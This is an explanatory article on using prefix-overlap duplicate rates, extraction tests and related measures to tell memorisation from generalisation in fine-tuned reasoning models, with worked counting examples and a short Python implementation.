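# Using prefix-overlap duplicate rates to tell memorisation from generalisation in fine-tuned reasoning models

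## Fine-tuning on worked solutions, and what counts as copying

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers often build one by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on problems with worked solutions. The model may then solve one of those problems correctly either by reproducing a solution from the training data or by using a method it has learned that also works on other problems. The duplicate rate, a measure from Chen, Gao and Wu's *CoScale-RL* (2026), is meant to distinguish these two cases by how much of the opening of a new solution matches the opening of a training solution.

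A small counting problem will serve as the example. In how many ways can six people split into three pairs? The answer is 15, and a training solution might run as follows:

> Call the people A to F. A can pair with any of the other five. Four people remain, and the first of them can pair with any of the other three. The last two form a pair. That gives 5 × 3 × 1 = 15.

Real training solutions are far longer. Those that Chen and colleagues used contain about 10,000 tokens of working before the final result.

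### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating until the solution ends. Lecture slides from Stanford University also describe text generation as repeated sampling from a distribution over next words.

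There is more than one way to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The formula appears in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides. The model first gives each candidate token *w* a score *s(w)*, and the temperature *T* divides the scores before they become probabilities:

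$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Suppose that after "A can pair with any of the other" the model gives probability 0.6 to "five", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "people" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature gives the most likely token more probability, while raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Writing "five" instead of "5" doesn't change the mathematics, but it can change the wording of the rest of a solution, because every later token depends on the text before it. Two solutions sampled from the same model for the same problem can therefore diverge within a line, and a model that can reproduce a training solution may do so in only some samples.

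### Training on given solutions and training on checked answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a problem as input and a training solution as the target. At each position the training procedure looks at the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the solution, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity to minimise is the loss, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write for a problem *x* and a solution with tokens *y₁* to *y_T* (here *T* is the number of tokens) as

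$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y₍<t₎* stands for all the solution's tokens before position *t*. The loss usually covers the tokens of the solution and leaves out those of the problem, as No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) explains. The same book gives a feeling for the scale: an average loss of 2.3 per token means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1, and at 1.8 the probability is about 0.165. At a loss of zero it would be 1 everywhere, and the model would recite the training solution.

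The loss favours copying. It does not reward "A has five possible partners" where the training solution has "A can pair with any of the other five", although the two mean the same. Supplying several solutions to each problem reduces this preference only slightly, because the loss is then lowest when the model spreads its probability over those solutions and gives none to a new one. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, call this limit perfect memorization, where generating text from the model amounts to drawing a training example at random.

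A model trained this way can learn a method because it uses the same parameters for every solution in the collection. A change that makes "five" more probable after a problem about six people, and "seven" more probable after a problem about eight, lowers the loss on many solutions at once. Storing each solution separately also lowers the loss, and the formula doesn't favour either outcome.

Training usually passes over the collection several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Chen and colleagues use 12 epochs in most of their fine-tuning runs, so those runs train the model 12 times on the exact wording of each solution.

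In reinforcement learning (RL) with checked answers, the model instead generates several solutions to a problem, and a checker rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. The update then makes the rewarded solutions more probable. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, a solution's weight in the update depends on its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions to the pairing problem end in 15, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct solutions get a weight of about +1.73 each and the six wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from. This is one reason to fine-tune on worked solutions first. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model that solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time may need 10,000 or more attempts at it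 for a stable update.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which prescribes the wording of a solution, with reinforcement learning, which reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. A model can still copy under reinforcement learning, because a solution copied from the earlier fine-tuning stage earns the full reward if its answer is right. Bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer also earns the full reward.

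To find out whether a fine-tuned model memorises or generalises, one has to examine the model itself, because researchers disagree about how much the training method determines the result. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) state their view in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Hou and colleagues argue that the result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on the source and amount of the training data, and Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, add the length of training and the strength of the original model.

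### Four ways to be right

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the pairing problem gets the same problem again and answers 15. It could have copied the training solution verbatim, starting with "Call the people A to F. A can pair with any of the other five" and continuing token for token to the end. Anyone who has the training data can detect this by comparing the two texts. A long exact match is hard to explain in any other way when the solution is 10,000 tokens long, but a match is weaker evidence when the solution is only five sentences, because there are few ways to begin.

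Paraphrased copying is harder to catch. The model might write:

> Number the guests 1 to 6. Guest 1 has five possible partners. The lowest-numbered of the four remaining guests has three possible partners. The last two guests go together, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairings.

The steps and their order come from the training solution, but the first token differs, so a comparison that stops at the first mismatch finds no overlap. Xiong and colleagues class such output as approximate memorisation, meaning that it is close to the training data in content, structure or phrasing without replicating it exactly. Only the similar plan suggests copying, and a model that had learned the method could write the same four sentences, so we cannot tell from the text alone whether the model memorised the solution or learned the method.

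In answer recall, the model has stored the number 15 and writes something fresh in front of it:

> The six people can line up in a row in 720 ways. If we pair them off from the left, many of these line-ups give the same pairs. Removing the repeats leaves 15 ways to pair them.

This solution matches none in the training set. Its working never establishes how many repeats there are, so the 15 cannot have come from it. That gap is the only sign that the answer was recalled, and smoother writing might hide it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also counts this as memorising, because the answer is correct but the reasoning does not justify it. Answer recall and copying can occur together. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes stored patterns that link an answer to a ready-made chain of reasoning, and examines whether recall depends on the answer or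 the reasoning.

Finally, the model may apply a method. It could begin with the same 720 line-ups and then do the missing step. Swapping the two people within a pair changes nothing, and neither does reordering the three pairs, so each way of pairing appears 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 times, and there are 720 ÷ 48 = 15 ways. This involves no copying, so there is no trace of copying to find. But the model could equally well apply the method in the words of the training solution, since fine-tuning lowered its loss for producing those words.

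Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, illustrate part of this range with a school exercise about clips sold in April and May. One output replicates the training solution, a second reaches the correct total of 72 in different words, and a third starts by doubling the given April figure of 48 and ends at 144. They take correct answers reached by varied routes as a sign of more general skill. This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, because paraphrased copying and answer recall also produce correct answers in different words.

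### Memorisation and generalisation

Part of the confusion in this area arises because "memorisation" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Chu and colleagues define it narrowly, as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also require nearly token-exact reproduction, and add that it typically succeeds only when the wording of the input changes little. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, use a broader, behavioural definition, in which a model memorises to the extent that it solves problems but fails on slightly changed versions of them, regardless of how its solutions are worded.

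The broad sense of "memorisation" is more helpful for judging a fine-tuned model. In this sense, a model memorises when it solves a problem from its fine-tuning data using something it stored about that problem, whether the wording of the solution, the steps in other words, or just the answer. It generalises when it solves a problem by a method that also works on problems outside that data. Verbatim copying, paraphrased copying and answer recall are therefore all memorisation, but comparing texts can settle only whether the model copied verbatim.

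This definition of generalisation is looser than some researchers would want. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for a search whose steps and length depend on the problem, and they point out that someone who has seen 10,000 exercises of one type may solve the next by familiarity. Here, a well-drilled routine still counts as generalisation if it gives correct answers to new problems.

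The same model can both memorise and generalise. Xie and colleagues compare it to a student preparing for an exam, who gets better at new problems through practice but may still stumble on a slightly altered version of a practised one. A model can copy the solution to one problem and work out the next, or do each in different samples for the same problem. It can even copy the first lines of a solution and calculate the rest. A copied solution also does not show that the model lacks the method, because supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the training wording whether or not it could have solved the problem without it.

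### Trained, held-out and perturbed problems

Accuracy is the share of generated solutions whose final answer is correct. If a model generates 16 solutions to the six-person pairing problem and all of them end in 15, its accuracy is 100%, whichever of the four explanations is true. That score gives some reason to expect success on similar problems if the model applies a method, but not if it copies or recalls, because the score then measures what the model has stored. The pairing problem is a trained problem, meaning that its solutions were in the fine-tuning data, and accuracy on trained problems cannot separate these cases.

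A perturbed problem is a trained problem altered so that the same method applies but the stored solution or answer is no longer correct. With eight people instead of six, the method gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, but a model that relies on what it has stored will tend to answer 15 again. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise relies on the idea that a small edit that changes a question's meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons, but may leave a recalled answer unchanged. The edit has to alter the mathematics, because if the six people just become six chess players, 15 is still correct and the test can't detect answer recall.

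Changing the number in a problem can also show that a model got the original answer by luck. There are 15 ways to split six people into pairs, but also 15 ways to choose one pair from six, so a model that confuses the two still gets the right answer. With eight people, the same mistake gives 28 instead of 105. Chen and colleagues increased the number of sides to make perturbed versions of a much harder related problem, about joining the corners of a regular 24-sided polygon in pairs with segments of equal length.

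A held-out problem is one that the developers kept out of the fine-tuning data. For example, they might hold out the question of how many ways five people can queue if two of them must stand next to each other (the answer is 48). The fine-tuning data then contain no solution to copy, unless they include a near-duplicate of the problem. The problem may still have appeared in the internet text used earlier to train the original model, which researchers call contamination.

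Failure on a held-out problem is also harder to interpret than failure on a perturbed one. The queue problem requires a different idea from the pairs problem, so a model could fail it despite having learned how to count pairings. A perturbed problem keeps the method fixed, so the comparison is closer, but eight people require one more step than six, and a weak model may fail for that reason alone.

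## The duplicate rate and the experiment it was made for

The duplicate rate comes from a preprint by Chen and colleagues, dated 22 January 2026, about training small reasoning models on problems that are too hard for them. Its main proposal is to collect several solutions to each problem instead of one solution to each of many problems. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional correct answer, so they wanted to know how many different solutions a weak model has to see in fine-tuning before it gets a problem right at all, a number they call *M*. They introduced the duplicate rate because they worried that a model given ten solutions to a problem might just memorise the easiest one.

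### Seven rounds of fine-tuning

The experiment used 90 combinatorics and probability problems from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of maths problems with solutions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten correct solutions to each. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct, seven times, starting from the original model each time. Each run used *M* randomly chosen solutions to every problem, with *M* set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10, so the run with *M* = 5 had 450 training solutions.

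All seven runs used 12 epochs, a batch size of 16 (the number of solutions behind each parameter update) and a learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and this one is ten times the rate in a companion experiment that was closer to ordinary training. Chen and colleagues call the setting extreme and say they chose it to maximise learning. It also suits a test for memorisation. Large updates and 12 passes over a small collection make memorising easier, so a low duplicate rate is stronger evidence against memorisation here than it would be after gentler training.

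The design is weaker for the question about *M* because raising *M* also raises the number of updates. Twelve epochs take about 70 updates with 90 solutions and 675 with 900. If the model first solves a problem at *M* = 10, the cause may be the ten solutions or only the extra training.

After each run the model generated 16 solutions to every problem, and a problem counted as solvable if at least one of the 16 ended in the correct answer. That is a low bar, and luck plays a part in passing it. If each generated solution has a probability *p* of being correct, the problem passes with probability

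$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

which is about 15% when *p* is 0.01 and 56% when *p* is 0.05. A problem that stays at 1% through all seven runs has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing at least once, so some of the problems that first passed at *M* = 5 or 7 may have done so by chance.

Chen and colleagues found that the number of solutions needed per problem has a long-tailed distribution, with some problems needing many more than others. They suggest that harder problems involve logic too complex for the model to pick up from a single solution. They give the distribution only as a plot.

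### What "under 10%" allows

Chen and colleagues compute the duplicate rate by comparing the opening of each generated solution with the training solutions, counting only exact matches, and keeping the highest proportion of prefix tokens that matches any one of them. In their example, there are two training solutions (*M* = 2), and a generated solution matches 10% of prefix tokens for one and 15% for the other, so its duplicate rate is 15%. The model's duplicate rate is the average over all generated solutions. Their wording leaves some details unclear, such as whether the 15% is a share of the generated solution or of the training solution.

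The rate was under 10% for every fine-tuned model. The text gives just this bound, and the average rate at each *M* appears only in the plot. Chen and colleagues offer the bound as their answer to whether training on several solutions encourages memorisation, without further argument.

A low duplicate rate is informative here because the generated solutions answer the same 90 problems that the model trained on. For each generated solution, the reference set contained *M* training solutions to the same problem, which the model could have copied. On held-out problems, a low rate would be almost guaranteed, because a solution about people in a queue cannot share a long prefix with a solution about pairs.

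An average duplicate rate "under 10%" doesn't by itself rule out substantial copying at the start of each solution. A tenth of a 10,000-token training solution is about 1,000 tokens, which is a lot of text to share by accident. The true averages may be far smaller than 10%, however.

A problem needs only one correct solution out of 16 to count as solvable. If that one is a complete copy of a training solution and the other 15 share nothing with any training solution, the average duplicate rate for that problem is 1/16, or 6.25%. Every solvable problem in the experiment could therefore have become solvable through a verbatim copy, and the average would still be under 10%. Reporting the rate separately for the correct solutions would show whether this happened.

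Complete copies of this length are hard to produce by sampling. If the model gives each token of a training solution a probability of 0.999, the chance of drawing 10,000 of them in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a model relying purely on memorised solutions may fail to reach the right answer after so many tokens. However, a single different token ends the match without necessarily ending the copying. The model may write "5" where the training solution has "five" and then return to the memorised text, but the duplicate rate counts nothing after the "5". The length of the solutions is therefore a reason to doubt exact copying from start to finish, a much weaker reason to doubt copying with small changes, and no reason to doubt answer recall.

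Accuracy on the trained problems also limits how many of the generated solutions can be complete copies. In the companion experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on up to 20 solutions to each of the 90 problems, at the lower learning rate, and 11.5% of the solutions it generated for those problems were correct. (When it was trained on one solution to each of 1,800 problems, 3.8% were correct.) Every training solution was correct, so a complete copy would end in the right answer, and at most 11.5% of the generated solutions can have been complete copies. This limit doesn't apply to the runs with the higher learning rate, where the model may have memorised more. Anyone who reports a duplicate rate could get the same kind of limit by also reporting accuracy on the trained problems.

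### Scores on held-out problems

If the models were not copying, they may have learned a method. Chen and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models on held-out problems in combinatorics and probability, before any reinforcement learning on the main problem set. The table gives the percentage of generated solutions with a correct answer.

| Test set | Number of problems | Original model | Fine-tuned, one solution per problem | Fine-tuned, several solutions per problem |
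|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54 | 24.7 | 17.9 | 23.2 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 200 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| AMC | 19 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| OlymMATH | 29 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The two models were fine-tuned on almost the same amount of data. One was trained on a single solution to each of about 32,000 problems, and the other on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems, so the experiment compares the effect of varied problems with that of varied solutions. The model trained on several solutions per problem did better on MATH-500 and OpenMathReasoning and worse on AMC and OlymMATH.

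I would not put much weight on the two reversals, to judge by the counts behind them.

 

On OlymMATH each model generated 128 solutions to each of 29 problems, 3,712 in all, so 0.24% and 0.51% correspond to about 9 and 19 correct solutions. On AMC the models differ by about 22 correct solutions out of 2,432, and a single problem, with its 128 attempts, could account for the whole difference. The standard deviations in the preprint (1.4 ± 0.24 and 2.3 ± 0.30 on AMC) match a calculation that treats every solution as an independent trial, which understates the uncertainty when there are only 19 problems.

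The gains also look smaller when compared with the original model. On MATH-500, the model trained on several solutions per problem scored 23.2%, slightly below the 24.7% the original scored before any fine-tuning, so its lead over the other fine-tuned model mostly means that fine-tuning harmed it less. It beat the original only on OpenMathReasoning, the source of the training problems. Chen and colleagues think the long style of reasoning was too much for such a small model. They value this stage as preparation for reinforcement learning, which raised the MATH-500 score to 40.7%.

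Fine-tuning on many solutions can leave held-out accuracy about the same. A model may avoid copying and still have learned little that works on new problems, so a low duplicate rate cannot replace a held-out test. The preprint doesn't show this happening in any one model, because it reports held-out scores only for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and duplicate rates only for one with 1.5 billion.

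### Giving the model the start of the text

Most research on memorisation uses a more forceful test, in which the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if *s* directly follows some *k*-token string *p* in the training data, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. For the pairing problem, *p* could be the problem followed by "Call the people A to F. A can pair with any of the other", and *s* the rest of the training solution.

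Carlini and colleagues took sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the training data of the GPT-Neo models, prompted the models with everything except the last 50 tokens, and counted a success only if the model produced all 50 exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, succeeded on 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and on 65% with 450. The sample deliberately contained a lot of repeated text, so these percentages don't apply to the training set as a whole. They still show that a model can memorise a text but reproduce it only when given a long prompt.

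Some of the successes must be text that any competent model could guess. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. They also found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, so a low duplicate rate in a 1.5-billion-parameter model doesn't mean the rate will be low in a much larger one.

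Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) applied this kind of test to fine-tuning data in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples, prompted them with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example, and checked whether they reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before validation performance peaked. The examples were mostly ordinary language tasks rather than long mathematical solutions, but the early rise makes an extraction test worth running after 12 epochs at a high learning rate.

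The test behind the duplicate rate is formally close to an extraction test. In fine-tuning, the solution comes directly after the problem, so the problem alone can serve as *p*. The main difference is the decoding method. Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding instead of random sampling because they wanted to find as much memorised text as possible, while Chen and colleagues sampled at random.

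A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that at every position of a 10,000-token training solution the model gives the correct next token a probability *q*, as long as it has followed the solution so far. The expected length of the shared prefix under sampling is approximately

$$q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With *q* = 0.99 this is 99 tokens, a duplicate rate of about 1%. Yet greedy decoding would reproduce all 10,000 tokens, because the correct token is the most probable one at every step. An average rate of 10% would require *q* to be about 0.999. In real models the probability of the correct token varies from step to step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a model can have memorised a solution almost perfectly and still have a duplicate rate near 1%.

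One way to avoid this effect is to measure the model's predictions without generating any text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks *token accuracy* on a fixed subset of 200 training examples. Token accuracy is the fraction of tokens in the training solution that match the model's most probable next token, given the true preceding text. Because the preceding text is always correct, one wrong prediction does not affect the others. In the example above, token accuracy would be 100%. High token accuracy isn't proof of memorisation either, since a model that understands a mathematical solution can predict much of it.

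### Counting the words that match

The measure most similar to the duplicate rate is a word count in *Fine PT-PT Web*, a September 2026 paper on a collection of European Portuguese web pages. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether AMALIA, a model trained on a preliminary version of the collection, had memorised it. For each of 1,000 documents, cut to at most 4,096 tokens, they prompted the model with the first half, generated a continuation by greedy decoding, and counted how many words matched the true second half before the first difference.

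AMALIA matched 0.696 words on average, and EuroLLM, the model its developers started from, matched 0.704. The longest match was 26 words for both. AMALIA matched six words or fewer in over 99% of cases. Vinagre and colleagues conclude that the extra training caused no meaningful memorisation beyond what general language patterns and overlap with other training data would explain.

Like the duplicate rate, this count stops at the first mismatch, so it misses a continuation that changes one word and then returns to the original. But a model given half the document and decoded greedily is much more likely to continue a stored text than one given only a problem statement and sampled at random. The low count is therefore better evidence than a low duplicate rate that the model had stored little text verbatim. The comparison with EuroLLM strengthens that evidence, whereas Chen and colleagues report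 no duplicate rate for their model before fine-tuning. This doesn't mean their fine-tuned models are likely to behave like AMALIA, because training 12 times on a few hundred solutions is very different from training on a web collection of billions of tokens.

### Being able to copy and tending to copy

Extraction tests examine what a model can reproduce when the prompt helps it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) distinguish this capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to reproduce in ordinary use. They compared the two in three models whose training data are public, searching the data for every text the models generated. They tested capability by prompting with the first 50 tokens of training documents, and propensity by using sentences that do not occur in the training data, a single common word, or no prompt.

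Short matches can arise by chance, so the propensity study's clearest results concern matches of at least 50 tokens. It cites evidence for that length from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), where OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of 50-token continuations from its training data but only 0.02% of continuations from outside it. In the propensity study, 9.0% to 13.6% of texts generated after a training prefix contained a match of at least 50 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. The figure was 0.4% to 0.9% after everyday sentences and 1.4% to 2.8% after sentences close in subject to the training data.

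Barmina and colleagues combine the two measurements in one score. If *f_p* is the amount of copying in the propensity test and *f_c* the amount in the capability test, then

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally in both cases, and a lower score means it copies mainly when prompted with training text. The score doesn't measure how much the model copies, since 1% against 1% gives the same 0.5 as 40% against 40%, so the two measurements are reported alongside it.

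Generating text with no prompt can bring out more copying than a training prefix does. With no prompt, 41.4% of the texts from OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, contained a long match, compared with about 9.0% after a training prefix, for a score of 0.82. Much of the copied text was coding exercises and other code. Repeated sampling also turns up more copying. When ten texts were generated from each everyday sentence, at least one contained a long match for 3.3% to 7.2% of prompts, several times the rate for a single text. Barmina and colleagues studied only models without fine-tuning for tasks or conversation, and they warn against applying their results to models that have had it. Their distinction is still useful for a reasoning model, though their percentages may not apply.

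The duplicate rate mainly measures propensity, though not quite in their sense, because a trained problem statement is both an ordinary request and the exact text that preceded the training solutions. Propensity is the relevant property for judging accuracy. If a model answers the pairing problem correctly without copying, that answer isn't a copy, even if the model could recite the training solution under a different prompt. A low duplicate rate is weak evidence that the model has not stored the solutions, because that claim is about capability.

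Testing both takes little extra work, because the same fine-tuned model can generate solutions from the problem alone and then from the problem plus the first 50 tokens of a training solution. Only the new tokens count towards a match. Suppose 2% of solutions contain a 50-token match without the prefix and 40% do with it. The score is 2/42, or about 0.05, and the model has stored a good deal of text that it seldom copies unprompted. If both figures are near zero, that is much better support for the claim that the model has not memorised its training solutions verbatim.

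## Computing and summarising the rate

Two people can apply the published description of the duplicate rate to the same generated solutions and get different numbers, because Chen and colleagues describe the calculation in a few sentences and leave parts of it open. Seemingly minor choices, such as the sampling temperature, can change the result far more than the formula does.

### The formula and what it leaves open

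Let *y* be a generated solution and *s* a training solution, both written as sequences of tokens. LCP(*y*, *s*), short for longest common prefix, is the length of their shared prefix, which is the number of tokens before the first position where they differ. If *y* begins "Call the people A" and *s* begins "Call the people P", and every word is one token, then LCP(*y*, *s*) = 3. For a reference set *R* and a divisor *L*, the duplicate rate of *y* is

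$$d(y) = \max_{s \in R} \frac{\mathrm{LCP}(y,s)}{L}$$

and the model's duplicate rate is the average of *d(y)* over all its generated solutions.

Chen and colleagues' appendix defines the numerator and the maximum, but doesn't fully specify *L* or *R*. *L* could be the length of *y*, the length of *s*, or the shorter of the two. For *R*, the phrase "any solution in the training set" suggests all training solutions, but the example for *M* = 2 compares a generated solution with only two, the number available for one problem. The appendix is still a better guide than the main text of the preprint, which is less specific and omits the word "prefix", so someone who read only that passage might count matches anywhere in the text.

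An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose *y* has 20 tokens, A and B are training solutions to the same problem, and C is a training solution to a different one.

| Training solution | Its length | Tokens shared with *y* | Divided by length of *y* | Divided by its own length | Divided by the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same problem) | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
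| B (same problem) | 12 | 3 | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| C (other problem) | 40 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |

If the reference set holds only A and B, and we divide by the length of *y*, the duplicate rate is 15%. Dividing by the training solution's length instead gives 25%, because B is short. Dividing by the length of *y* but searching the whole training set also gives 25%, because of C.

The choice of divisor matters most when one text is much longer than the other. A model might recite a 10,000-token training solution and then spend another 10,000 tokens checking it. Dividing by the length of *y* gives 50%, although the model has reproduced the whole training solution. Dividing by the length of *s* gives 100%. If the software cuts *y* off after 1,000 copied tokens, dividing by the length of *y* gives 100% and dividing by the length of *s* gives 10%. Dividing by the shorter length gives 100% in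 both cases, but it also gives a high rate to any very short solution that happens to start in a common way. For reasoning models, the length of the training solution is the safest default because extra text from rambling or looping doesn't lower the rate. This holds as long as the token limit is higher than the longest training solution.

Reporting the length of the shared prefix in tokens as well avoids having to choose a divisor. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, report a similar measure, "matching length", which is the amount of text a model reproduces before its first deviation from the original. They count characters because different models split text into different tokens. But raw lengths can mislead when comparing different kinds of text. In their experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for 50 epochs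 on two collections, stories and mathematical abstracts, then gave it 20 tokens of each text and let it write the next 128. The model reproduced 94% of the abstracts exactly and 83% of the stories, yet the average matching length was shorter for abstracts (450 characters) than for stories (464), probably because 128 tokens of a mathematical abstract contain fewer characters.

Adding training solutions to the reference set can only raise the maximum overlap or leave it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues found more memorised text when they searched for a model's output anywhere in the training data than when they compared it only with the true continuation. Some of the extra matches are real copying from an unexpected source, such as a near-duplicate problem, and others are stock openings. It is best to compute the rate against solutions to the same problem, report the whole-set rate next to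 it, and examine cases where the two differ widely. The report should also give the size of the reference set. In the experiment on *M*, the models fine-tuned on ten solutions per problem had ten chances of a match where the first model had one.

For a collection of this size, the whole calculation fits in a few lines of Python, where `y` and each `s` are lists of token numbers:

```python
def shared_prefix(y, s):
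    k = 0
    while k < len(y) and k < len(s) and y[k] == s[k]:
        k += 1
    return k

def duplicate_rate(y, references):
    return max(shared_prefix(y, s) / len(s) for s in references)
```

### Preparing the texts

The comparison stops at the first mismatch, so a trivial difference at the start, such as an extra line break before the first word, can bring the rate to zero even for a complete copy. A trivial similarity at the start raises the rate even when the rest of the text is different.

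All texts have to go through the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and the natural choice is the fine-tuned model's own. It is safer to convert each generated solution to plain text and tokenise it again than to use the model's original tokens. A model can write "pairings" as one token or as "pair" and "ings", and comparing token IDs would count these as a mismatch even though the text is identical.

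The next step is to remove fixed tokens, which match in every comparison. Some come from the chat template, the set of markers that software puts around a problem and a solution so that the model can tell them apart. Many reasoning models also begin every solution with a marker that opens the working. Suppose that in the invented example the first two tokens of *y*, A, B and C are a marker and a line break. After removing them, *y* has 18 tokens and shares none with A and one with B, so its rate against the same problem's solutions, measured by its own length, falls from 15% to 5.6%. Stock phrases such as "Okay, so I need to find" are better left in, because the model could have written something else and deleting them by hand can lead to arbitrary decisions. They can be accounted for by measuring how often they match by chance.

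Reasoning models usually write long working and then a short final answer, sometimes with a tidy explanation. The working and the final part need separate scores. The duplicate rate excludes everything after the working diverges, even a final explanation copied word for word. A second comparison starting at the final part would detect that copying. But when the final part is only "15", every correct solution matches it in full, and averaging that 100% into the main rate would make correct solutions look copied.

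Some outputs have no final part because they reach the token limit first. Chen and colleagues report that an early version of their 0.5-billion-parameter model often failed to produce the token that ends a solution. They set a limit of 25,000 tokens on their benchmark tests to avoid truncation, and 16,000 in the companion experiment on trained problems. Truncation also affects comparisons between models, because *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models trained for more epochs finish their solutions more often. If the length of *y* is the divisor, a model that copies 1,000 tokens and then loops to a limit of 16,000 gets 6.25%, while one that copies the same 1,000 tokens and stops at 10,000 gets 10%. It is better to flag truncated outputs, state their share, and give the rate with and without them than to drop them, which would remove mostly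 wrong solutions and change the mix of outputs.

A quick way to check the preparation is to run the training solutions through it as if the model had generated them. Each should have a duplicate rate of 100%. A lower rate means that some step processes training solutions and generated text differently.

### Finding the longest match quickly

The Python loop above compares each generated solution with every training solution. For 90 problems with 16 generated solutions and ten training solutions each, that means 14,400 comparisons if solutions are compared only within the same problem, or about 1.3 million if each is compared with all 900 training solutions. Most comparisons end after a few tokens, so the loop is fast enough at this scale. An index is worthwhile for larger collections or repeated measurements during training.

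One option is a prefix tree. The root represents the empty text and each branch adds one token, so every node represents a prefix of at least one training solution. To look up *y*, the program starts at the root and follows the branch for each token of *y* in turn until no branch matches. The depth reached is the length of the longest prefix that *y* shares with any training solution. Lookup time depends on the length of the match and hardly at all on the number of training solutions. The tree can use a lot of memory, since 900 solutions of 10,000 tokens could need nearly nine million nodes. A compressed tree stores each stretch without a fork as a single branch, so it needs at most about two nodes per solution, plus the texts.

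The other option is to sort the training solutions as a dictionary sorts words, by their first token, then their second, and so on. Solutions that share a prefix then stand next to each other. A binary search finds the place where *y* would go by repeatedly halving the list, and the longest match must be one of the two neighbours of that place. Say the sorted list contains solutions that begin as follows:

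> Call each person
> Call the people
> Choose any person
> Number the guests

A generated solution that begins "Call the six" belongs between the second and third lines. It shares its first two words with the line above and none with the line below, so no line matches more than two. The search takes about 10 comparisons for 900 training solutions and about 15 for 30,000. It needs to store only the texts and their order.

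*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property of neighbours to trace a model's output to 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in about 4.5 seconds per response. Its index is split into parts, so the program searches each part and keeps the longest match, which also works for a training set spread over several files. Because matches can start anywhere, it uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text where a match could start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with the word "banana", whose endings in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". With a suffix array, searching a text of length *T₁* for a query of length *T₂* takes time proportional to *T₂* log *T₁* instead of *T₂* × *T₁*. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, built an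 index whose search time doesn't grow with the training data, but it takes 29 bytes per token of text, compared with 7 for a suffix array. The duplicate rate only concerns matches from the first token, so sorting whole solutions is enough.

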